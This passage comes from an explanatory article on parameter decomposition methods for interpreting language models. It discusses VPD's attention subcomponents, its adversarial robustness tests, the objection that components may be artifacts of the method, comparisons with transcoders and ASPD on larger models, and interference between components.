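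Unlike transcoders, VPD works on attention as well as MLPs. The second layer's query matrix has only 15 active subcomponents and its key matrix has 48, so every attention score is mostly a sum over 720 query-key pairs. For each pair, the weights determine how strongly the two subcomponents interact at any distance between tokens. One pair's interaction was strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing its query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect. To read these interactions, Bushnaq and colleagues needed data only to determine whether each subcomponent's activation is usually positive or negative.

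The method also gave an example of the problem Drori described. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that made this prediction when the rest were simply removed, and found 14. This set failed completely under an adversarial search, which kept many more subcomponents. In the original model, removing the second layer's attention outputs that appear in the larger set cut the probability to 0.015. Under simple removal, the same change left it at almost 1, which would wrongly suggest that these attention outputs don't matter.

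### Whether the components belong to the network

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim object that learned components may reflect the decomposition method's objective rather than the model's own computation. Heimersheim co-wrote the first parameter decomposition paper, which assumes that a network's weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. The paper describes whether this holds beyond toy networks as an open empirical question.

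Bushnaq and colleagues reply that, unlike a transcoder's features, VPD's subcomponents stay within the original network's structure and add up to its weights. This alone isn't enough, because someone could invent a component for every sentence in the training data and add one more to make the total correct. But those components would ruin each other's outputs if they were left on, so VPD rules them out by requiring the network to work with any combination of unimportant subcomponents left on.

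They also varied the number of subcomponents available to VPD. Across an eightfold range, 6,500 to 7,000 were always active, while transcoders used more features whenever more were available. This is evidence that VPD isn't producing spurious components to satisfy its objective, because we would then expect it to use the extra capacity too.

The trained decomposition only partly meets the requirement, which is the main weakness of this defence. When the adversarial search ran for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, because the search had found a combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose reduction destroyed the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness, but they don't know how much is enough. They don't aim for complete robustness because a strong enough adversary can combine the random interference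 in unused parts of any network.

Editing a subcomponent is another way to test its description. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the write direction of one subcomponent so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects, but they had picked a task that suited VPD, and a standard fine-tuning method did better when it had 947 examples. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, training worked better when it changed only the one subcomponent whose description mentioned German exclusively. Both results suggest that some subcomponents do what their descriptions imply, but neither experiment tested a typical one.

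Larger models are a harder test. In a post announcing their paper, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the VPD researchers described the approach as "more-or-less ready" to use on models that people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried it on one matrix in each of three larger models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. A language model saw four pieces of text on which a component was active and one from another component, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time:

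| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder, treated as a decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

On the two larger models, VPD's components could be recognised no better than by chance. Cao and colleagues think this is because VPD learns from the model's final output, many layers after the matrix being decomposed. They ran VPD themselves, so better settings might improve its results, but the claim that it is ready for large models looks premature.

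ASPD learns from the matrix's own output and switches each component on with a feature learned from the model's activations. This makes the components easier to interpret, but the training doesn't require them to add up to the original weights or to survive partial removal. Cao and colleagues tested VPD's extra requirements and left them out because they had mixed or harmful effects. ASPD therefore works on larger models partly because it drops the conditions that Bushnaq and colleagues use to answer the objection. Much of what applies to transcoders also applies to ASPD.

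### Why the components still interfere

Parameter decomposition splits each matrix separately, but a virtual weight is a product of matrices. If one matrix is a sum of components that write along u₁, u₂, … and a later matrix is a sum of components that read along v₁, v₂, …, their product contains a term for every pair of components, with strength uᵢ · vⱼ. The decomposition does not force the unwanted terms to be zero.

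For example, suppose one matrix writes five features along the pentagon's directions and the next matrix reads them along the same directions. A perfect decomposition would find five components in each matrix. The 25 virtual weights between them would be the entries in the pentagon's table, including the 20 that are interference.

In larger models there are too many pairs to check by hand. Cao and colleagues also split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small into 6,144 components each, which gives about 38 million pairs between any two matrices. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, so two unrelated directions typically overlap by about 0.036, and the largest chance overlap among 38 million would be about 0.2. To find the pairs that matter, Cao and colleagues multiply each overlap by an average over text:

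interaction = E[g₂ e₁] × (u₁ · v₂)

Here e₁ is the first component's activation, and g₂ is 1 when the second component is active and 0 otherwise. This is nearly the same as expected residual attribution, so it also scores pairs of components as zero if they are never active together in the sample.

VPD's importance values also help separate real interactions from interference, since a subcomponent can be strongly active without affecting the output. But the network that predicts these values uses the model's activations, so the values depend on the model's input too.

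Subcomponents also interact inside an MLP. The first matrix's subcomponents all feed the same neurons, and each neuron applies its nonlinear function to their combined input, so the effect of one subcomponent can depend on all the others. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how strongly subcomponents influenced each other on particular prompts, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain how the later values are calculated.

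They expect the interactions to be simpler than they could be, because the network performs better when, for example, the part of an MLP that stores the location of the Eiffel Tower and the part that adds up months don't disturb each other. To check, they measured how often pairs of subcomponents were important at the same time and fed the same neurons. In the first layer, most pairs scored low, and many of the high scores came from closely related subcomponents or from a few that interacted with nearly everything. The second layer had many more strong interactions, which they think may mean that its decomposition went wrong. They call the measure crude, and it doesn't show how much any interaction changes the model's output.
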